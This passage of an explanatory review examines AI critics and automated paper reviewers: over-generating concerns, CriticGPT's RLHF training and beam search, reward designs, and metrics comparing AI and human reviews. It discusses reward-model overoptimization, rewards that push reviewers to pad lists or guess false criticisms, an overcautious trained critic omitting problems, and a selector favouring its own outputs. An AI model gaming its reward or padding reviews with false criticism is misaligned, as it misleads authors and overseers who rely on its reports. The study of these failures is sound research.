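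Neither list is short enough to use, however. Even the refilled one has about 37 concerns for every human issue it covers. Adding to it also took steadily more attempts, which Parsa and Rezaei explain with a formula. If a generated concern has probability p of being new, the tool needs 1/p attempts on average to find a new one. That is two attempts when half of the generated concerns are new, and ten when only one in ten is. As the list grows, p falls. The model had to write 16,143 concerns to keep 5,120.

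The last part of the list was the least productive. Going from 256 to 512 concerns per paper raised coverage weighted by seriousness from 0.692 to 0.849, but used more than half of all the tokens. The final 128 concerns per paper added only nine human issues across the ten papers, or one for every 142 concerns. When Parsa and Rezaei tried stopping after two rounds that produced little new, they got about 113 concerns per paper and a weighted coverage of 0.660, using 8% of the tokens.

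Requiring more varied viewpoints didn't solve the problem. When Parsa and Rezaei set detailed quotas for each persona, the share of concerns that the tool rejected as duplicates rose from 37.1% to 74.5%. In another version, they asked for a concern for each combination of paper section, type of problem and persona, but let the model answer that there was no issue. It gave that answer 56.7% of the time, so it didn't always invent a concern when the format allowed it to report none.

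Using different models was more effective. On 93 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek each generated 32 concerns and reached coverages of 0.387 and 0.423, or 0.535 combined. The combined list is twice as long, so any 32 additional concerns would have produced some of this gain, but each model found hundreds of human issues that the other missed. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect with planted errors. Their best single model caught 71.6% and six models together caught 83.3%, though an author who read the combined output would also have to read the mistakes of all six.

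### Reducing 256 concerns to 32

A large pool would do little harm if the tool could pick out the best concerns before anyone read them. Parsa and Rezaei tested this by having a selector keep 32 of 256 concerns for each of ten papers. For comparison, they computed the result of a perfect selector, which could not exist in practice because it would need the human reviews to identify the matching concerns.

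The realistic selectors saw only the paper and the concerns. They grouped similar concerns into 32 clusters and chose one from each. Among the models tested, Qwen scored each concern separately, while Kimi compared concerns with one another in a tournament.

| Selection | Weighted coverage | "Precision" |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 concerns | 0.793 | 0.051 |
| Perfect choice of 32 | 0.793 | 0.406 |
| Perfect choice of one per cluster | 0.755 | 0.384 |
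| Kimi, one per cluster | 0.442 | 0.206 |
| Qwen, one per cluster | 0.402 | 0.191 |

The perfect selector loses no coverage because the pool covers only about 13 human issues per paper, so 13 well-chosen concerns out of the 32 would be enough. Kimi keeps 56% of the pool's weighted coverage and Qwen keeps 51%.

The 0.051 in the last column is almost certainly the number of distinct human issues covered divided by the number of concerns, not the share of concerns that are correct. The pool has 2,560 concerns for the ten papers, and 5.1% of that is about 130. The perfect selector keeps 320 concerns, and 40.6% of that is also 130, so both figures fit this ratio. The last column of the table for Wu's panels shows the same ratio, which fell there from 0.65 to 0.31.

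A value of 0.051 does not mean that 95% of the concerns are wrong, or even unmatched. In the refilled pools of 512, a fifth of the concerns matched a human issue, and Parsa and Rezaei did not complete an expert check of the rest. The highest possible ratio is also low. The ten papers have about 18 human issues each, so a list of 32 concerns that covered every issue would score only 0.56.

Most of the loss in weighted coverage came from choosing within the clusters. The perfect selector lost only about four points when the concerns were sorted into clusters, while Kimi and Qwen lost more than thirty points beyond that. Similar concerns were not interchangeable, since in about half of the clusters with any match, only one member matched. Qwen's scores were little help in finding that member, because the correlation between a concern's score and its actual value for coverage was 0.16.

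Parsa and Rezaei's figures give no sign that writing eight times as many concerns and then selecting from them produced a better short list. Kimi's selection covered 0.39 of the human issues without weighting, while DeepSeek covered 0.42 on a separate set of 93 papers by generating 32 concerns in the first place. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, so the small gap means little. The large pool did cover more of the human issues, but the selectors could not find the concerns that provided the additional coverage.

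### How much depends on the matcher

All these results depend on which concerns a model classifies as the same. Parsa and Rezaei used GPT-5.6 Sol and counted two concerns as a match if the model gave a match probability of at least 0.70. Of 45,568 pairs, 660 met that threshold with Sol. When DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the same pairs, only eight met it. Eight pairs can cover at most eight of the 178 human issues, so coverage would fall from over 70% to below 5% even though the reviews were the same.

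Fichtl and colleagues found that two matchers agreed on average coverage, which is much more reassuring. Parsa and Rezaei attribute the discrepancy they found to how the two models used the probability scale in this setup. A lower threshold for DeepSeek might have removed much of it. But a developer who changes the matcher and keeps the old threshold could wrongly conclude that the reviewer has changed dramatically.

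The model that selects concerns can also distort the selection. Parsa and Rezaei gave Sol mixed pools of concerns from several models, without identifying which model wrote each one. Of the 320 concerns Sol chose, 319 were its own. Its concerns may have been better, or Sol may have been biased toward its own style. Since Sol was also the matcher, a high coverage score for its selection could not show which explanation was right.

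Both experiments are small. Wu's 20 papers belong to 12 projects, all by the same author, and several are successive drafts of one paper. Parsa and Rezaei's main comparisons use ten papers from a single conference, and some of these comparisons change more than one setting at a time. The difference between 80 and 140 covered issues is probably too large to be due to sampling chance. Kimi's advantage over Qwen is about five human issues across all ten papers, too few to rank the two selectors.

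## Does training a critic cause it to report too many problems?

Wu's panels and Parsa and Rezaei's pools produced longer lists without changing the models' weights. Training does change them, so a poor reward could make a critic pad every review it writes. In experiments so far, a critic that OpenAI trained on people's overall preferences became more cautious, while one that Wang and colleagues rewarded for recall of human points wrote far too many criticisms. The effect of training is harder to determine for most trained paper reviewers, because their rewards combine several aims and few include a check on whether a criticism is true.

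### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes ChatGPT more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on people noticing mistakes, which gets harder as the answers improve. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. Its critiques consist of quoted passages of the code, called highlights, each with a comment on what is wrong.

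The closest predecessor to McAleese and colleagues' work is *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate human critiques, mainly of summaries. One of their worries was that a critic might report too little, since a model may detect a poor answer without pointing out the flaw. McAleese and colleagues used larger models and more realistic tasks, and trained the critic with RLHF.

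They needed code with known faults. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, edited it to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own bug description, and rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

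- Does it point out the inserted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem? (This is the rating for comprehensiveness.)
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one fake problem, or hallucinated bug?
- Is it concise?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

Separate ratings were necessary because a critique can be good in one way and bad in another. One that catches a serious bug but also makes a false claim may well be more useful than one that raises two correct quibbles. McAleese and colleagues compare the first two ratings to recall, since a critique that covers more points usually scores higher on both. They note that longer critiques are also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

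The reward model learned to predict only the overall rating. OpenAI had told the contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, so the reward reflected both the benefit of finding more problems and the harm of padding, weighted as the contractors thought right. OpenAI then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

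The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique had found a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Critics that OpenAI trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques were better.

### A more cautious critic

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own and that an earlier contractor had noticed. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons. The paper attributes this partly to fewer nitpicks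 and hallucinated problems, though human critiques had far fewer of both.

These results are for CriticGPT with an added search step. Without it, the trained critic could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on the naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues say this is because the critic had become more conservative, with much higher precision but lower recall, and because it had received less training than the ChatGPT model used for comparison. CriticGPT had both higher precision and higher recall than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time, so RLHF did more than trade recall for precision.

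McAleese and colleagues found that the trained critic also omitted many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. One would expect this, because the contractor rating a critique knew about one or more particular bugs. A critique that named only those bugs would do well, while any further comment might count as a nitpick. A critic trained this way can miss kinds of problems that nobody thought to insert.

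The trained critic, though cautious, still had some use on other material. McAleese and colleagues ran it without the search on a large set of mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic was not necessarily wrong in the other 76% of the cases it reported, since a criticism can be correct but too minor to change a rating much. But some contractors may have accepted a criticism only because they were shown it.

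### Force Sampling Beam Search

To make the critiques longer again, McAleese and colleagues used a method they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It changes nothing in the model's weights. It makes the critic write more highlights than it otherwise would and uses the reward model to choose among the results:

1. The search begins the critique with the mark that opens a highlight, so the critic has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
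2. The reward model scores the four, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search strips the ending from each of the two, adds another opening mark, and has the critic write four continuations of each, which gives eight new candidates.
4. The search repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates.
5. From all 28, the search picks the critique with the highest value of

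reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

The forced openings keep the critic from stopping when it has nothing more to report, so the search deliberately produces too many comments and relies on the reward model to reject the bad ones. The length modifier sets how much lower a longer critique can score and still be chosen over a shorter one.

Suppose three of the candidates have the following scores (the numbers are invented):

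| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | **2.3** | 3.1 |
| Long | 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.3** |

The reward model scores the short critique highest, and the search also selects it when the modifier is 0.1. The medium critique has two more highlights but scores 0.4 points lower, a drop of 0.2 per added highlight, so the search selects it when the modifier is between 0.2 and 0.4. The long critique adds another two highlights but scores a further 0.8 points lower, so the search selects it only when the modifier is above 0.4.

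The modifier adds the same bonus for a true highlight as for a false one. Only the reward-model score can distinguish them, so the search keeps a false highlight if it lowers that score by less than the bonus. With a large enough modifier, the search would choose the candidate with the most highlights.

### The trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the setting with four. On the naturally occurring bugs, settings that gave longer critiques produced a higher share of comprehensive critiques, but also a higher share with spurious claims. A developer can choose the tradeoff between the two after training.

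The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques longer and more comprehensive. The ChatGPT versions averaged between four and seven highlights, and none matched the highest precision reached by CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained for the task.

The curve may overstate the decline in quality, because the contractors rated whether a critique had *at least one* nitpick or fake problem. If each comment has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with five has a 41% chance. The share of critiques with a false claim would more than double even though the comments were no worse. McAleese and colleagues' ratings are a good guide to how often readers will see a false claim, but they don't measure how much validity falls from one comment to the next.

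Teams of contractors and CriticGPT did better than any point on the curve. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, delete or edit its comments and add others. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, though still more than those of people working alone. A person who has read the code can evidently reject some false comments that the reward model lets through. But OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

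It is not clear which point on the curve is best. OpenAI wanted critiques that would help people produce better training data, so the ideal test would run the whole RLHF process for each setting and compare the final models. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better data. In one test of this assumption, contractors had to decide which of two programs correctly solved a difficult competition problem, and critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them.

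CriticGPT therefore both missed problems and reported false ones. Contractors disliked nitpicks, and training on their overall judgment produced a critic that sometimes left out too many problems. Adding a bonus for each highlight restored the missing problems but also produced more false ones.

### When the reward model is wrong

A reward model only approximates the judgments it learned from, and strong optimisation can exploit the difference. The classic demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

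When the best of several samples was chosen, the true score was approximately d(α − βd), where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and further optimisation makes the outputs worse. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

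Wang and colleagues wanted to train a critic on examples without human critiques, so they built a model to predict the reward that a human critique would have given. When they left this model unchanged, its accuracy gradually fell during training because the critic's output moved away from the examples the model had learned from. Updating the model alongside the critic kept its accuracy high.

PaperCritic is a more direct example. Ryu and colleagues trained the judge model behind its soundness check to imitate GPT-5.4. When they used the same small model without that training, the reviewer's precision fell by 27 percentage points, from 47.4% to about 20%, and its coverage fell by almost 18 points. Even when a reward penalises false criticism, the reviewer can still produce plenty of it if the judge is too weak to detect it.

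### What trained paper reviewers get rewarded for

Several groups have trained paper reviewers with reinforcement learning, though their rewards differ considerably. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) and *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) present two such systems. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) describes PaperCritic, a successor to REMOR. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) present two others.

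| System | What the reward counts | Reward for coverage | Penalty for false criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| REMOR | Shares of sentences on eight aspects of a review; word overlap with the manuscript | Only of topics and of the manuscript's wording | None |
| REM-CTX | REMOR's terms; agreement with descriptions of the figures and an assessment of novelty | As for REMOR | Only for contradicting those two texts |
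| ReviewRL | Closeness to human ratings; format; a judge model's preference | Indirect: the judge considers completeness | Indirect: the judge considers factual accuracy |
| InternReviewer | Similarity to a human review; format and length; use of search; citations | Indirect, through similarity | Only for invented references |
| ActReview | A rubric written for one type of weakness in one paper | Within that type of weakness | Through the rubric |
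| PaperCritic | F1 of validity and coverage | Direct | Direct |

Only PaperCritic's reward directly counts the reference concerns that the reviewer finds. The other rewards can still encourage or discourage long reviews in less obvious ways.

REMOR's reward has nine terms. Eight of them each measure the share of the review's sentences that deal with one aspect, such as criticism, praise or suggestions. Writing more sentences does not by itself raise a share, but a false criticism counts as much as a true one. The ninth term, METEOR, measures how much of the manuscript's wording appears in the review. Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one version with equal weights and another with weights they estimated from about 130 human comparisons of reviews. The estimated weights total nine, with 8.67 on METEOR and only 0.01, the minimum, on criticism.

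Taechoyotin and Acuna found the reviews from the version of REMOR with human-derived weights too long and redundant, and those from the version with equal weights concise and direct. This was their own reading, not a blinded test, but their explanation is convincing, since a longer review can repeat more of the manuscript. Both CriticGPT and this human-weighted version of REMOR used human preferences, with opposite effects on length. CriticGPT's reward model learned from critiques judged by OpenAI's contractors, who were told to mark down nitpicks and wordiness. REMOR summarized a small set of votes as weights on nine surface features, of which word overlap happened to predict the votes best.

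The successor, REM-CTX, adds two reward terms that measure how many of a review's sentences about the figures or the paper's novelty agree with what other models wrote about them. Taechoyotin and Acuna report that each term improved the agreement it targeted without harming the other scores. However, the criticism score tended to fall during training when the novelty agreement score rose. A reviewer that disagrees with the machine-written assessment loses reward even when it is right, so this reward may well suppress some valid criticism.

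ReviewRL's main source of feedback on content is a judge model, which compares each review with a reference for completeness, detail and factual accuracy. Reviews grew longer early in training, then their length levelled off. Zeng and colleagues had another model rate the results from 1 to 5. After reinforcement learning, topic coverage rose from 4.07 to 4.36, correctness of claims from 4.18 to 4.52, and absence of hallucinations from 4.15 to 4.62. Without the judge in the reward, all three ratings stayed within 0.03 points of their starting values. On these ratings, coverage improved without loss of correctness. But the ratings on all seven dimensions rose and fell together, so the rating model may have been responding to a general impression of quality, and Zeng and colleagues did not count false criticisms.

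InternReviewer's reward adds half a point for a review of 2,000 to 10,000 characters and subtracts half a point for any other length. Su and colleagues justify this by arguing that good reviewers address the most critical issues and do not try to cover everything. The reward also subtracts a full point for an invented reference, but it penalizes an invented flaw only if the flaw makes the review less similar to the human one. Su and colleagues show how each part of the reward rose during training, but not what happens when one is left out.

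The human evaluation of InternReviewer also provides little evidence about the effect of training. People preferred its review to a human one in 85% of comparisons, against 80% for the model before training and 90% for GPT-5.2. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty comparisons per system. The gain from training would then be a difference of one comparison.

ActReview is the clearest case of a paper reviewer that writes less after reinforcement learning, because it reports the number of criticisms. The user names a type of weakness, such as missing theoretical justification, and the model either says what is wrong with the paper in that respect or says it found nothing. GPT-5.4 writes a separate rubric for each training example after seeing good answers and typical bad ones. A response that breaks any of the rubric's hard constraints gets no reward.

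The model made 1.74 claims per query before reinforcement learning and 1.24 afterwards. The reference answers contain 1.37 on average, and GPT-5.1 made 2.84. Ma and colleagues treat the lower number as a sign of better calibration, but caution that too few claims may mean missed weaknesses. They also compared rewards using a model-judged score for the overall quality of the claims. The model scored 59.4 before reinforcement learning, 60.7 after training with one fixed rubric for all examples, 65.1 with a judge's direct score, and 69.3 with the individual rubrics. This comparison doesn't measure the number of claims, so it doesn't show which feature of the reward led the model to make fewer.

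Short answers to separate queries can still add up to a long review. Ma and colleagues tested the model on 360 pairs of a paper and a weakness the paper did not have. The model reported nothing for 78.3% of them, although its training data contained no such examples. It still answered 95.4% of the queries about weaknesses that were present. To review a whole paper, a user would have to ask about every type of weakness, and at this rate about one in five queries about absent weaknesses would produce a false claim.

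### Training on coverage alone

No published experiment appears to have trained a reviewer on coverage alone and then measured how many of its concerns were valid. Wang and colleagues come close, but they combined their recall reward with a reward for choosing the better of two answers and did not report how many of the additional critiques were correct.

In the reward they adopted instead, the matcher first discards nitpicks and compares only the core arguments. The critic receives a bonus only if it picked the right answer and its arguments have an F1 above 0.5 against the human ones. The bonus is the same at 0.51 as at 0.90, so a critic that has passed the threshold gains nothing by adding more points. A critic trained this way used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on a test set, compared with 1,633 for one rewarded only for its choices, and words such as "incorrect" and "unusable"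 became more common. This suggests more specific criticism, though we can't tell from word counts whether the criticism was right.

The best evidence on paper reviewers comes from Ryu and colleagues, who retrained PaperCritic with parts of its reward removed or replaced. Precision here is the share of concerns that are both sound and substantive. The figures are averages over papers, so F1 cannot be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

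| Reward | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| Without coverage | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Without the check for soundness | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Without the check for substance | 52.8% | 35.2% | 36.1% |
| Match precision in place of validity | 22.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |

The reviewer trained without the soundness check is the closest to one trained on coverage alone, though its reward still favoured concerns that would be serious if true, whether or not they were true. Its precision was probably lower than before reinforcement learning began, since the previous stage, fine-tuning on examples, gave the same base model a precision above 20%. If so, the reward made the reviewer less accurate.

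Removing coverage from the reward had the opposite effect. Nearly two thirds of the concerns the reviewer raised were sound and substantive, but it found only a tenth of the concerns on the reference list. This is an extreme form of the caution that McAleese and colleagues saw in CriticGPT. A reward for precision alone favours a reviewer that raises only a few safe concerns.

The last row matters most for current practice, because many studies compute F1 from match precision. When Ryu and colleagues used this ordinary F1 as the reward, coverage fell by about four points, but the share of valid concerns fell by more than half. Under this reward, a valid concern that matches no human concern scores the same as a false one. It also encourages weak reviewers to guess, because when F1 is low, adding a concern with even a small chance of matching can raise the expected score.

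But training for coverage does not have to reduce precision. PaperCritic was trained only on machine-learning papers, but Ryu and colleagues also tested it on Nature-family papers. There, precision rose from 34.0% for the untrained model to 76.3%, and coverage rose from 30.0% to 49.7%. On legal contracts, coverage rose from 15.0% to 37.3%, while precision barely changed, from 13.7% to 14.7%. In code review, coverage nearly doubled, from 8.9% to 17.0%, and precision rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.3%.

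## How well does agreement with human reviewers measure a good review?

Match precision, which was a poor training reward for PaperCritic, is also commonly used in evaluations. It rests on the assumption that an unmatched concern is a mistake. In the largest expert test of that assumption, scientists judged most of the unmatched concerns from automated reviewers to be correct, but those reviewers had written very short lists.

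### The expert study

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, by Seungone Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 concerns about 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, and the scientists chose ones they felt qualified to judge. Every paper had published referee reports and a public manuscript from before the review, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers.

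Kim and colleagues used up to three human reviews per paper and split them by hand into concerns, averaging 8.8 per review. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, run as agents that could open supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Their instructions allowed at most five concerns per paper, and fewer or none if the paper had fewer than five significant problems. The AI reviewers averaged 4.2 concerns.

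The scientists first judged whether each concern was correct, and rejected it if they had even slight doubts about its main point. They rated the correct ones as significant, marginally significant, or so minor that the review would be better without them. If a concern was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Kim and colleagues call a concern "fully positive" if it got the best rating on all three questions.

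On 27 papers, a second scientist independently rated the same 908 concerns. The two raters agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them. They agreed on significance for 59.9% of the concerns that both thought correct, and on evidence, the last question, for 88.0% of the concerns that reached it.

The agreement on correctness is less impressive than it looks. The raters accepted about 89% of the concerns, and two people accepting that share at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by lopsided ratings, and it gives 0.82. But the raters often disagreed about which concerns were wrong. Of the 165 concerns that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 36. The average rates of correctness are therefore more reliable than the verdict on any single concern.

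### Concerns that no human raised

About 74% of the AI concerns matched a concern in at least one human review of the same paper, and 26% matched none. Kim and colleagues compared the scientists' ratings of the two groups of concerns.

| Rating of AI concerns | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| At least marginally significant, if correct | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| Highly significant, if correct | 63.5% | 57.6% |
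| Enough evidence, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Fully positive | 54.8% | 48.1% |

The difference in correctness could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), but the difference in high significance is unlikely to be (p < 0.001). Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers find the major problems that humans also raise and add valid points of somewhat lower priority. Disagreement between raters tends to make any two groups look more alike, so the real gap in correctness may be wider than 2.6 points. It would have to be many times wider to justify treating unmatched concerns as wrong.

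One paper used neural networks to model the electrons in solids. GPT-5.2 pointed out that the paper's main text and algorithm described the central equation differently, and that the submitted code allowed either version. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who rated the concern was impressed and said that reading code takes too much time to do regularly. Human reviewers can miss a real problem because they lack the time to look for it.

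The experts judged about 84% of the AI concerns correct overall (0.74 × 84.4% + 0.26 × 81.8%), so the match precision of 74% understates correctness by ten points. Two kinds of error partly offset each other, which narrows this gap. In every 100 AI concerns, match precision counts about 21 correct but unmatched concerns as mistakes and about 12 wrong but matched concerns as successes. It therefore misclassifies about 33 concerns in 100, while accepting every concern would misclassify only 16.

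Whether match precision overstates or understates the share of valid concerns depends on what counts as valid. If a valid concern must be correct and worth keeping in the review, about 78% of the matched concerns and 71% of the unmatched ones qualify. The overall share is then about 76%, very close to match precision, but only because the number of matched concerns that aren't valid nearly equals the number of unmatched ones that are. If only fully positive concerns count, the share is about 53%, and match precision overstates it by more than twenty percentage points.

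### How incomplete are human reviews?

The human reviewers in the study mostly raised different concerns. On average, one human covered 25.8% of another's concerns about the same paper. A single AI reviewer covered 27.1% while listing about half as many concerns.

Such a small overlap suggests that reviewers could raise many more concerns than any one of them does. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population similarly, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If every reviewer of a paper had the same chance of raising each concern in a common pool, an overlap of 25.8% would mean that each reviewer raises about a quarter of the pool. With 8.8 concerns per review, the pool would contain about 34.

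Three reviewers together would raise 1 − 0.742³, or 59%, of that pool. A fourth human reviewer whose concerns were all valid would have an expected match precision of only 0.59 against the first three. In practice, reviewers overlap mainly on the problems that are easiest to notice, so the real pool is larger than this estimate and the fourth reviewer's score would be even lower.

In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured which topics reviewers leave out by sorting the comments on 3,900 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS into 23 categories. A single reviewer covered 5.1 categories on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. At least one reviewer discussed the experiments in 97% of papers, but reproducibility came up in only 67% and statistical rigour in 20%. Not every absent category is an oversight, since few papers raise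 questions of plagiarism or anonymity, but it seems unlikely that the statistics in the other 80% of papers warranted no comment.

Human reviews contain mistakes too. In the expert study, the scientists judged 92.3% of the concerns from the human reviewer they rated best on each paper to be correct, compared with 79.1% for the one they rated worst. When Kim and colleagues excluded human concerns that the scientists had found wrong, minor or poorly supported, a single AI reviewer's coverage rose from about 27% to 36%, with no change to the AI reviews.

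### Matching the same part of the paper or the same criticism

Coverage also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose one reviewer complains that a figure lacks error bars and another that its colours are hard to distinguish. Both criticise the same part of the paper, but fixing one problem would not fix the other. Kim and colleagues measured coverage under a loose rule, which requires only that two comments address the same part of the paper, and a strict rule, which also requires that they make the same criticism. The coverage numbers above are all based on the strict rule.

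| Who covers a human reviewer's concerns | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer leads a human by twenty points under the loose rule but by only about one point under the strict rule, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The AI reviewers wrote about many of the same parts of the paper as the humans but often found different problems with them. An author who received only the AI reviews would miss most of the humans' criticisms, even if the AI reviewers scored well under the loose rule.

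Over-generation also raises coverage more when matching is loose. A paper has a limited number of figures, sections and main claims, and a reviewer that finds a fault with each could cover most human concerns without making any of the same criticisms. Wu's loose similarity threshold probably gave the long lists in that study some of this advantage.

Even the strict rule needs a matcher, which makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of concerns. On 164 pairs they had labelled by hand, it recognised 61 of the 70 true matches and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. They adjusted their percentages for these error rates, assuming the rates hold for all pairs. The hand-labelled set contained no pairs in which both concerns came from human reviewers, so the 25.8% overlap between human reviewers is less certain than the figures for AI reviewers.

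The matcher compared each AI concern with about two dozen human ones on average. At a false-match rate of 3% per pair, just over half of the AI concerns with no real counterpart would get at least one false match if the errors were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because the hand-labelled set had about twice the usual share of near misses. But if the adjustment did not remove all the false matches, more than 26% of the AI concerns had no real counterpart. Some of those would be in the matched group, which would make the two groups look more similar than they are.

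### Skipping the categories that humans left out

Deng and colleagues designed CoCoReviewBench to reduce the effect of gaps and errors in human reviews. They compare an AI review with the human ones separately in each of 23 categories and skip any category in which no human commented. For example, a remark about statistics doesn't lower the AI reviewer's score if none of the paper's human reviewers commented on statistics.

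Deng and colleagues also tested whether gaps in the human reviews had lowered the AI reviews' scores. They divided the AI reviews into comments in categories that the humans had covered and comments in categories that they had not, and had a model score both parts against the same human reviews. On a scale from 1 to 5, the comments in uncovered categories scored 0.27 points lower on correctness, averaged over four models. They interpret this as bias against valid comments, but "correctness" here means agreement with the human reviews, so some drop was almost inevitable. The uncovered comments also scored 0.15 points lower on clarity, which should not depend on what the humans wrote. Those comments may have been somewhat worse, or the scoring model may have rated them lower on everything because they had no counterpart in the human reviews.

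To remove human errors, Deng and colleagues look for points that an author or another reviewer disputed. They decide who was right using the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer explains the decision on the paper. They discard the opinions they judge wrong and merge opinions that make the same point. The discarded opinions make up about 6% of the merged list.

When PhD students checked this filter on 50 papers, it was right in 81% of the cases where reviewers disagreed with each other but only 67% of those where an author disagreed with a reviewer. For disputes with authors, its accuracy was 80% on accepted papers and 50% on rejected ones. A negative meta-review often doesn't mention the disputed point, and the students then tended to side with the reviewer. The filter also cannot catch a mistake that nobody disputed.

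CoCoReviewBench's scores for agreement within categories are more plausible than scores based on word overlap. One word-overlap measure ranked the older open model Llama 3.3 70B above human reviewers and GPT-5.2. In CoCoReviewBench, GPT-5.2 scores 3.91, a held-out human reviewer scores 3.55 and Llama scores 3.30.

But skipping a category only helps when it has no human comments. Nearly every paper has a human comment on its experiments, so a valid new objection to the experiments can still lose points for not resembling what the humans wrote. In a skipped category, false concerns aren't penalized either, so an automated reviewer could pad its list there without lowering its agreement score. Deng and colleagues also report how many categories each review covers, but that number doesn't show whether the comments are right.

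### Agreement with one expert

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, accept that reviewers differ and ask an AI reviewer to agree with only one of them. Their "Max-Recall" rule computes coverage separately for each human reviewer and keeps the highest value:

Max-Recall = the maximum, over all human reviewers, of (that reviewer's concerns with a match ÷ all of that reviewer's concerns).

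Suppose three people review a paper and raise eight, six and four concerns. An AI reviewer matches two of the first person's, three of the second's and none of the third's. Its coverage of the combined list is 5/18, or 0.28, but its Max-Recall, the highest coverage of any one person's list, is 3/6, or 0.50. Under Max-Recall, an AI reviewer that thoroughly covers one person's concerns doesn't lose points for missing what the other two noticed.

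Max-Recall doesn't account for whether the matched expert was right, and it favours agreement with reviewers who raised few concerns. If an AI reviewer has a 30% chance of matching any given concern, independently of the others, it has a 51% chance of matching at least one of the two concerns in a very short review, which would give it a Max-Recall of at least 0.50. A paper with five reviewers also gives more chances of a high score than a paper with three. As with ordinary coverage, an AI reviewer can never lower its score by adding concerns.

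Max-Recall changes only the coverage side. Li and colleagues still use ordinary match precision. They tested models on 1,000 machine-learning papers, with these results for the weaknesses that each model listed:

| Model | Max-Recall | Match precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.22 |

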